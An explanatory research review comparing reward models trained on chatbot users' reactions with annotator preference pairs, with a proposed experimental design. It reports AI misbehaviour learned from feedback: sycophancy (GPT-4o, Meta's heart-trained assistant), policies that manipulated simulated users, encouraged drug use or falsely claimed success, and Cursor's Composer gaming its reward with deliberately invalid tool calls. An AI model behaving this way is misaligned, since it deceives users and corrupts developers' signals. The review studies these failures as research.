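| Benchmark | Before training | WildFeedback conversations | Random conversations |
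| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from training on WildFeedback conversations are small but appear on every benchmark. This is further evidence that learning from a log can transfer to new prompts without a reward model. Most of the benefit disappears with random conversations. Results for other models were mixed. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on the hard prompts, while two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models mostly gained a point or less.

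Adapting to one person takes far less data. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers, and after 50 exchanges the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time. The language model that played the user also judged the answers, so real people might not see as large a change.

The method still needs a follow-up user message for every response it learns from. To train on 20,000 new prompts, a developer would first have to find users to send those prompts, whereas WildReward can score the responses immediately.

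### Online DPO with WildReward

Peng and colleagues trained on 20,000 new prompts from Infinity Instruct, a public collection of instructions. They used gpt-oss-120b to rate the prompts' difficulty and removed the easiest and hardest. About 60% of the 20,000 were subjective tasks, and the rest were split equally between mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward model chose from eight responses per prompt for online DPO and from four for offline DPO.

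| Benchmark | Before training | Offline, WildReward | Online, ArmoRM | Online, WildReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 48.0 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
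| Average | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

The best evidence that WildReward works on new queries is that its choices improved the policy on all six benchmarks, even though the prompts didn't come from WildChat and the responses didn't come from the chatbots in WildChat.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how WildReward compares with preference-pair models. The only competitor was ArmoRM, the weakest baseline on RM-Bench Normal. Nearly three-quarters of WildReward's lead over ArmoRM comes from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o mini judged the answers. On the other four benchmarks WildReward leads by an average of 0.9 points, and it loses on MMLU-Pro. Its 2.2-point lead on MATH-500 amounts to 11 of the 500 problems. The gains on the two judged benchmarks show only that GPT-4o mini preferred the answers, though Peng and colleagues interpret them as evidence that WildReward captures authentic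 human preferences.

A stronger preference-pair model might have done much better. When Jin and colleagues trained the same policy with online DPO and the preference-pair model Athene, its AlpacaEval score rose by 56 points, compared with 8 for WildReward. The two experiments used different judges, prompts and training settings, so their results don't establish which reward model is better, but they do show that 8 points is a modest gain for this policy on this benchmark.

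Peng and colleagues attribute the weak offline result to the fixed responses, which stop resembling the policy's own as training changes the policy. This fits the earlier comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, where online pairs also did far better than offline ones. But here the offline pairs were also chosen from fewer candidates, four instead of eight. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of four responses are on average 2.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.8 for eight. The responses in each offline pair therefore probably differed less in quality, which would make the pairs less informative even if the policy never changed.

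### Newer models and other languages

WildReward learned from user complaints about old chatbots. Kleine Buening and colleagues say the WildChat responses they used came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and they show that imitating such responses can hurt a model's performance. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to reproduce the responses in WildFeedback, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Three of its other four scores also fell, but creative writing rose from 8.0 to 12.6.

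A reward model doesn't imitate the responses it learns from, so it avoids the worst of this problem. But it learns which faults to penalise from the mistakes of old chatbots. A reward model trained on thousands of complaints about ignored instructions may be of little use for comparing two responses that both follow the instructions and differ only in how sound their arguments are. The online DPO experiment doesn't test this, because it uses Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024 and is no stronger than many of the chatbots in the log.

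Another limit is that Peng and colleagues used only English and Chinese conversations. Developers could use WildChat conversations in other languages, but they would have to check how well the labeller recognises polite complaints in each one.

More data from the same old log would not solve the first problem. Peng and colleagues suggest updating reward models as new conversations arrive, which would keep the complaints current. It would also further favor companies that run a chatbot, because they get new conversations every day while everyone else waits for a public release.

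## What happens when a model is trained to earn users' approval?

A company with its own chatbot can release the trained policy and count how people react to it, which Peng and colleagues could not do. Han and colleagues did this with Meta's general-purpose assistant, Meta AI. Training on heart reactions earned the assistant more of them, but also made it gushing, less helpful by annotators' standards and too quick to say goodbye. OpenAI and the software company Cursor have also described side effects. Preference pairs can teach flattery too, so these failures alone don't show that annotators are the safer source.

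### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they seemed to indicate lasting satisfaction. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and someone who enjoys chatbots may both tap hearts and come back, whatever the quality of the responses.

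Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team built a training set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether a response had received a heart, given the response and up to ten turns of conversation. Messages without a heart counted as negatives, as in the naive method.

Raising the share of hearts changes what the model's output means. The odds of a heart are 1 to 999 in production and 1 to 9 in the training set, which is 111 times as high. To recover the production figure, divide by 111:

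production odds = [output / (1 − output)] / 111

An output of 0.5 means even odds in the training set but odds of 1 to 111 in production, or a chance of about 0.9%. An output of 0.9 corresponds to a 7.5% chance in production. The conversion never changes which of two responses scores higher, so best-of-N selection picks the same response with or without it.

Comparing policies by their average output is less safe, because the policy with the higher average can receive fewer hearts. Suppose all of one policy's responses get an output of 0.5, while half of another's get 0.9 and half get 0.05. The first policy has the higher average output (0.5 against 0.475), but the second would receive about four times as many hearts (on 3.8% of responses against 0.9%). Han and colleagues appear to average the uncorrected outputs, since their baseline policy averages 0.022, about 20 times the real heart rate.

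The average scores still predicted live results well. The team scored ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average with the change in heart rate it had produced in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a high correlation.

This correlation is better evidence than the model's ROC-AUC of 0.85 on later conversations. Hearts cluster in companionship chats, personal writing and goodbyes, so that score could come largely from the prompt effect. The prompt effect can't explain the correlation, because every version answered the same prompts.

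Both tests measure only how well the model predicts hearts. The team found that it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, and expected it to be useful only for tone. The model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, the same bias that Peng and colleagues had to correct in their WildChat labels. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward during policy training.

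### Three policies in a live test

The policy was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, trained with three reward models at once. The helpfulness model was a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, trained on annotators' preference pairs. The safety model was also trained on annotated pairs. These two had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every run, while the heart model's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The results therefore show the effect of adding an approval reward to rewards learned from preference pairs, not the effect of training on hearts alone.

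Han and colleagues then assigned users at random to one of the three policies. Each policy answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
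| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, compared with 1,097 and 1,280 for the other two. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger one. They are calculated as if prompts were independent, but one user can leave many hearts. The smaller gain might not be statistically significant in a stricter analysis, but the larger one probably would be.

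The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because the scale has an arbitrary zero, but the difference between two scores can be interpreted. If the drop were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time for a drop of 0.25 and 52% for a drop of 0.07. So the policy with 28% more hearts was noticeably less helpful by annotators' standards, and it also had more safety violations than the baseline. This doesn't fit the claim in the paper's summary of gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

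The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length stayed within 2% of the baseline's. The rate of heart reactions from users rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The policies produced farewells because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The heart model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and a policy can produce a farewell at any point. One high-scoring reply to a greeting was a message about how nice it had been to chat. With the larger weight, the policy replied "Bye!" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both policies trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

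But farewells probably explain little of the 28%. Even if every "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the heart rate. Most of the gain must come from something else, presumably the warmer tone. It is less clear whether the warmer tone is reward hacking. Someone seeking comfort may be better served by a warm reply, but a heart doesn't show whether the advice was good.

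The gain is also weak evidence of lasting satisfaction. The rate of heart reactions in live use rose by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the correlation between hearts and retention implies that this rise would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

The team suggests, but didn't test, combining the rewards differently, so that hearts count only for responses with a high helpfulness score. A farewell would then earn nothing unless the user was actually leaving.

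### The GPT-4o update

A few weeks before Meta's paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update, fully released on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

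The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other updates, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

Thumbs feedback is therefore a likely contributor, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. The company also doesn't describe the primary reward signal, so we can't use the episode to compare thumbs feedback with preference pairs.

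OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who rates advice with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down seconds after reading it can't yet know how the advice will turn out.

The tests before release had the same weakness. Users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version, but such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no evaluation of sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when live trial results look good.

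Han and colleagues recommend using their heart model to screen new versions before release, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The GPT-4o episode is a good argument for those checks.

### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already found behaviour much worse than flattery, though only with simulated users. Language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this feedback with repeated rounds of KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad and doesn't need a separate reward model.

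| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the fault | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
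| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had been through safety training and almost never behaved this way outside the advice setting. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned them too.

In a second experiment on therapy-style chat, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to encourage those users and gave the others sensible advice. A small minority is enough because a policy that is always cautious pleases only the 98% who reward caution, while one that adapts to the user pleases everyone. The conversations contained hints about which users were easily led, and the result held even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

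Common safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chat, but it improved scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. With 2% of users rewarding harm, those scores were no different from the original model's. The team also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming success, but it then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

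The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't show how common such people are. Later accounts from real products describe milder problems, such as the farewells at Meta and the flattery in GPT-4o. Neither account reports that a model targeted vulnerable users, but an average over a million prompts could easily hide behaviour aimed at 2% of people.

Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to manipulate than users. A policy usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user may reveal a lot in the conversation before rating the response. Annotators lose some of this protection when they chat with the model themselves.

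### Rewarding what users do

A model can easily win approval with words, so developers might prefer to reward useful actions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that turns users' responses into rewards and can deliver a new version of the model every five hours. The course publisher Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026.

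In a live test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company gives no margins of error. A kept edit is probably better evidence of quality than a heart, because programmers have a practical reason to remove code that doesn't work.

Composer still learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0, an invalid call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The filter in the booking experiment had a similar flaw, since a policy could avoid a thumbs-down by switching to behaviour that the filter didn't catch.

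Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions before risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, edits would have become much rarer. Cursor's engineers solved this by changing the reward function, and solved the first problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use, because people with work to do notice it. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But that condition is hard to meet, and it didn't hold in either case. The engineers found the drop in editing by separately monitoring the share of responses with edits.

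### Flattery in preference pairs

Preference pairs also reward agreement, since responses in existing preference data are more likely to be chosen when they match the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) credits this finding to Sharma and colleagues and takes it as a sign that human judgements contribute to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that the effect remains after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

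Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models have learned the same preference. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

Some of this may be due to the reward models' inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reward model with that limitation and no bias towards agreement would favour the agreeing responses on about half of the prompts. The same result means the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. With best-of-N selection, larger values of N made sycophancy more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second.

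A small bias in a reward model can become a large one in the policy. Under RLHF's penalised objective, the best policy weights the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β). Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and all agreeing responses score 0.1 higher than all corrections. Annotators would then prefer agreement only 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so the policy agrees 40% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 65% of the time.

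Real scores vary within each group, so the highest-scoring responses matter most. A few agreeing responses with very high scores can make a policy more sycophantic, even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

How strongly annotators prefer one response also matters. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine of ten comparisons, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing response is dangerously wrong. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But Bradley-Terry scores follow log-odds, which average (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average.

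The amplification formula applies to any reward, including a heart score. It may explain why "bye" became about four times as common in Meta's test, although it was only twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising is 0.1, the gap between the two kinds of response. Developers could use this penalty with either kind of reward model, but they would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

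### Annotators asked to reward engagement

A second Meta project shows that preference pairs can cause problems even with careful curation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, and annotators compared responses by how engaging they were. Training on preference pairs can therefore target users' enjoyment as directly as training on hearts does.

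Bradley-Terry models trained on these pairs supplied the main reward. The team also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes, but gave them a smaller role because the signals were still noisy after extensive filtering. It eventually used only two, continuing and thumbs-up, to select examples for fine-tuning. It did not use hearts, the main signal in the earlier Meta study, for this. The team regards the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

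The team also had to filter the preference pairs. They removed pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour length or emojis. They also checked later versions for phrases and formats that had become more common. The heart model's scores, by comparison, had a correlation of only 0.10 with length, so length seems to influence them less than tone does.

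Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. The exception was version 12. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users active on a given day hardly changed.

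Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The three later versions followed this rule, and engagement grew again. The annotator-based reward had kept rising after the real goal stopped improving, a failure that can also occur with a heart score.

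### Are users more easily flattered than annotators?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Their reason is that people favour responses that match their own beliefs. If one person in ten holds a misconception, an independent annotator will share it about 10% of the time, but a user who states it in a prompt will nearly always believe it.

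The conjecture can also apply to annotators. Some annotators in the *CharacterFlywheel* project chatted with the characters and then judged the replies, which put them in nearly the same position as users. Developers could also show users' prompts to independent annotators, which would keep the requests realistic without having people judge replies about their own beliefs.

Han and colleagues ran a comparison that sounds closer to a direct test. They trained one reward model in the usual way on a public set of annotators' preference pairs about helpfulness. For another, they randomly kept one response from each pair, labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost, and trained an ordinary classifier. The classifier was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better response in held-out pairs, and the gap became marginal after 100,000 examples.

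This shows that a reward model can learn to rank responses from single labels on unrelated prompts. But the labels came from annotators who had compared both responses. That comparison removed the prompt effect, as in the split pairs of Sun and colleagues, and any tendency to reward a pleasant goodbye. The experiment measures the loss from changing the format of the data, and using real users' reactions would probably add further losses.

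## What experiment would make the comparison fair?

Han and colleagues changed the format of the labels but kept the same judges, whereas published comparisons of WildReward with preference-pair models change four things at once: the judges, the reward model's training loss, the labeller (if any) that assigned the labels, and the backbone, which is the language model that training started from. A fair experiment would vary these separately. Nobody appears to have done this for user feedback, but a team at NVIDIA has done something similar for annotators' ratings and preferences.

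### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences from the same people. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two responses. They first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

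The team averaged the three most similar preferences for each prompt. They dropped prompts where those three varied widely or the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. They then trained reward models based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry on preferences | 91.5 |
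| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted Bradley-Terry on preferences | 93.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted Bradley-Terry on ratings converted to pairs | 92.9 |

The weighted version multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a mistake on a "much better" pair counts three times as much as one on a "slightly better" pair. With that change, Bradley-Terry and regression scored 0.3 points apart on RewardBench. This gap means little, because a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point.

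The match wasn't exact, because the regression models made two passes through about 20,000 rated responses, while the Bradley-Terry models made one pass through 6,766 pairs. The team also picked each model from several saved versions by RewardBench score, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

Preferences contained information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Pairs converted from ratings lack this information. When the team trained policies directly with DPO, collected preferences gave 52.8 on Arena-Hard and converted ratings gave 47.7. The policy scored 55.7 before training, so neither helped on that benchmark. A comparison of formats should therefore collect each kind of judgement directly.

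These results suggest that the loss matters less than the judgements, at least when the judges are careful. But the annotators, unlike chatbot users, saw both responses when they rated each one, so the experiment provides little evidence about how user reactions would compare with preferences.

### Four reward models on one backbone

The central experiment needs four reward models, all trained from the same backbone on the same WildChat requests.

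| Source of the judgement | Pointwise objective | Bradley-Terry objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' reactions | The category of the user's follow-up message | The response before a complaint against the one after it |
| Curated judgements | Annotators' ratings of the same single responses | Annotators' choices between the same two responses |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the source, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the objective. The annotators shouldn't see the user's follow-up, and those who rate single responses shouldn't see a second one. Both pointwise models should use the same four categories and the same ordinal loss.

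Bradley-Terry has only two outcomes, so the columns also differ in how finely the labels grade quality. If annotators grade how strongly they prefer one response over another, the loss developed by Afsharrad and colleagues can remove that difference for the curated judgements.

The first run would train each model on the same number of judgements, perhaps 20,000. At 50 cents each, the annotators' 40,000 ratings and choices would cost $20,000. A pair contains two responses but only one judgement, so the team should also report how much text each model was trained on.

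The second run would give each source the same budget. By the rough estimate in the section on scaling, labelling WildReward's 186,000 examples would cost about $1,500. The same amount would buy 3,000 human comparisons, or 1,000 if three people judge each pair. The extra judges may be worth paying for. In the NVIDIA experiment, skipping the filter for disagreement lowered the best model's score from 93.7 to 92.7. Also using every annotation, instead of the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3.

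A fifth model could train first on users' reactions and then on a few thousand annotated pairs. Wang and colleagues got their best results by training on ratings and then on preferences, while the reverse order scored only 92.2. Many developers with a chat log could afford some annotation, so this model may be the most practical option.

The experiment should be repeated on a second backbone. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several backbones and found that the backbone largely determined performance in some areas. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. A result from one backbone could therefore reflect that backbone's earlier training. Each reward model should also get the same number of training runs and the same hyperparameter search, and its final version should be chosen using data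 outside the test set.

### Pairs from complaints

A log contains a possible preference pair whenever a user complains and the chatbot tries again. WildReward's training data includes about 131,000 complaints, so getting 20,000 pairs would require a usable second attempt after roughly one in seven. But the second response isn't always better. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave real complaints to a small model, it fixed the problem only 53% of the time, and many chatbots in WildChat are older than that model.

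The safest rule is to keep a pair only if the user reacts well to the second response. The same person has then judged two answers to nearly the same request, so the effects of the prompt and the user's general leniency mostly cancel. But few users say thanks, so this rule would discard most pairs. A looser rule would accept any second response that draws no further complaint, but that would include cases where the user gave up.

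Even a correct pair can teach the wrong lesson:

- The second response may fit a wish that wasn't in the original request, such as a vegan recipe. The team could add that wish to the request, but the first response would then lose for ignoring something the chatbot hadn't been told. It is probably better to drop such pairs.
- Second attempts often begin with an apology. A reward model could learn that apologies are good, so the team should delete them. They could then train a small classifier on the responses alone, without the request. If it easily picks out the second attempts, the pairs still contain a giveaway.
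- All the pairs come from requests where the first response displeased someone. They contain little about how to choose between two good answers.

Having annotators choose between the same responses would help measure these problems. If they often prefer the first response in the log, its pairs either contain errors or reflect needs that outsiders can't see. The annotators should see the responses in random order, because order can affect the choice. In the NVIDIA data, annotators preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

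### What does the user contribute?

Two additional control models would show how much of a reaction label comes from the user, which the four models alone don't show. Both would be trained with the pointwise objective on the same responses as the model trained on real reactions.

In one control, the labeller assigns a category after seeing the conversation and the response but not the user's next message. The shares of the four categories should match those in the real labels, because a lenient labeller could otherwise change the result. If a reward model trained on these labels does as well as the one trained on real reactions, the users' next messages added nothing useful to what the labeller could already see.

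Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the same logic when they compared revisions made with and without the user's complaint. Nobody appears to have run this control for a reward model.

Users also influence this control indirectly, since it includes only responses that someone reacted to. Another version could use labeled responses drawn at random from the whole log. If the resulting reward model did just as well, developers wouldn't need users' reactions even to find informative examples.

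For the other control, the team swaps follow-up messages between conversations before labelling, so that each response gets a different user's reaction. The team should swap messages between similar requests, such as two requests for Python code. Otherwise the labeller would see "I wanted surnames, not first names" after a poem and probably treat it as neutral.

Shuffling within topics breaks the link between a reaction and the response that drew it but keeps part of the prompt effect. If requests for code draw more complaints than requests for poems, they still will after the shuffle. The control is therefore a baseline for tests that compare different prompts.

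| Labels | What the reward model can learn from them |
| --- | --- |
| Real follow-ups | The user's verdict, the prompt effect and the labeller's own judgement |
| No follow-ups | The labeller's own judgement |
| Follow-ups shuffled within topics | The prompt effect of the topic and the labeller's own judgement |

The labeller's own judgement appears in the first and last rows because Peng and colleagues' instructions allow it when a message is unclear. The team should remove that exception from the main experiment and test it separately. They should also repeat the labelling with another language model and have people label a few thousand follow-ups to see how often each labeller is wrong.

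Finally, the team should test the untrained backbone with the same scoring instruction, as a baseline for all the models.

### Do better benchmark scores produce better policies?

Two large tests suggest that benchmark scores are a good guide to how well a reward model works for best-of-N selection, but a much weaker guide to how well it works for training. Benchmark scores alone may therefore not be enough for a fair comparison, even though training policies is expensive.

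*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced PPE, describes an unusually direct test. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and had nine reward models choose the preferred responses. They then trained one policy on each reward model's choices with DPO and put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 blind votes in six days.

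Five policies scored above the original Llama model and four slightly below it. The best had a 38-point lead on the Arena's scale, which means it would beat the original about 55% of the time. Accuracy on PPE's human preferences was the best predictor of these results, with an overall correlation of 0.77.

RewardBench scores were a poor predictor of how well the trained policies performed. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model scores about 94% on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it ended up 5 points below the original model on the Arena's scale. Athene-8B scores about 85%, and the policy trained with it gained 31 points.

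With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and highlighted the ones that worked best, which tends to exaggerate the correlation. The result is stronger evidence against relying on RewardBench than for relying on PPE.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results. Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good ones.

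Some reward models with higher benchmark scores did worse when used to train a policy because they didn't suit that policy. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if both descended from Llama 3.1. It also fell when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy was trained on.

Given these findings, the policy and all the reward models should start from the same model, so that no reward model has an advantage. A tie between the trained policies also wouldn't prove that the reward models are equally good, since PPO can produce similar policies from reward models that differ widely in accuracy.

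A fair test must also account for the reward models' different scales. One might give scores from 1 to 4 and another from −30 to 3, so the same KL penalty would constrain the policy trained on the second much less. The team should train each policy with several penalties and compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model. This would also show whether one kind of reward model fails sooner as training continues.

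### Four tests

People should judge the reward models' choices between responses to the same prompt, because an LLM judge could miss the errors that users complain about. The judges should include both independent annotators and the people who wrote the prompts, who may be easier to flatter but know better what they needed.

The test prompts should come from users whose conversations aren't in the training data, and the responses should come from newer models than those in the chat logs. Using newer models would show whether complaints about old chatbots are still useful for judging current ones.

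The test across prompts should use labels from a random sample of another chatbot's users, who are asked whether the response did what they needed. A reward model trained on user reactions would have to beat both the shuffled control and a model given only the request.

The last test is to randomly assign users to the trained policies for several weeks. The team could count how often people return or keep the code they were given, and ask them a week later whether the advice worked. Hearts and thank-yous can't be the main measure, because they favour the policy trained to elicit them. Independent annotators should also check the responses for flattery, false claims and needless refusals.

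### How large must the tests be?

Suppose one reward model picks the better response 75% of the time and the other 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, with separate test items for each model, the number of items per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.02² ≈ 7,150

Both models can judge the same items, which usually reduces the number. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them, so the number depends on d, the share of items on which exactly one model is right:

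n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.02²

If d is 20%, about 3,900 items are enough, and if it is 10%, about 2,000. Two models trained from the same backbone will probably make many of the same mistakes, so d may be fairly low. If their mistakes were unrelated, d would be 36.5% and the comparison would still need about 7,150 items, but both models could be tested on the same set.

If exactly one of the two reward models is right on 20% of items, JudgeBench's 350 pairs can reliably detect only accuracy gaps of about 7 percentage points or more. That minimum falls to about 3 points with RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts and about 1 point with PPE's 16,038 human preferences.

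If each human judge errs at random on 16% of items, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to a measured gap of 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.16), or about 1.4 points, so the test needs about 8,500 items instead of 3,900. When the total number of votes is fixed, one vote per item is better than three votes per item on a third as many items, because the extra votes don't remove enough error to make up for the lost items.

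These numbers account only for chance in which items are in the test. Training the same reward model twice can also give different scores, so a 2-point gap between single runs of each model wouldn't be convincing even with 16,000 items.

The live test needs far more people, about 38,000 per policy, to detect a rise from 40% to 41% in the share of users who return. Only a company with a popular chatbot could run it, but a university group could do the rest of the experiment.

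### Which results would favour each side?

The team should decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie. One point on the same-prompt test would be reasonable, as long as the test is large enough to detect it.

| Result | What it would favour |
| --- | --- |
| Reactions match or beat curated judgements at equal counts, and beat both controls | User feedback, because each reaction is as informative as a paid judgement and much cheaper |
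| Curated judgements win at equal counts, but reactions win at equal cost | User feedback for developers who already have a large log |
| Curated judgements win at equal counts and at equal cost | Preference pairs or ratings, depending on which curated model did better |
| Reactions do no better than labels made without the follow-up | Neither side, since an LLM judge could supply the labels |
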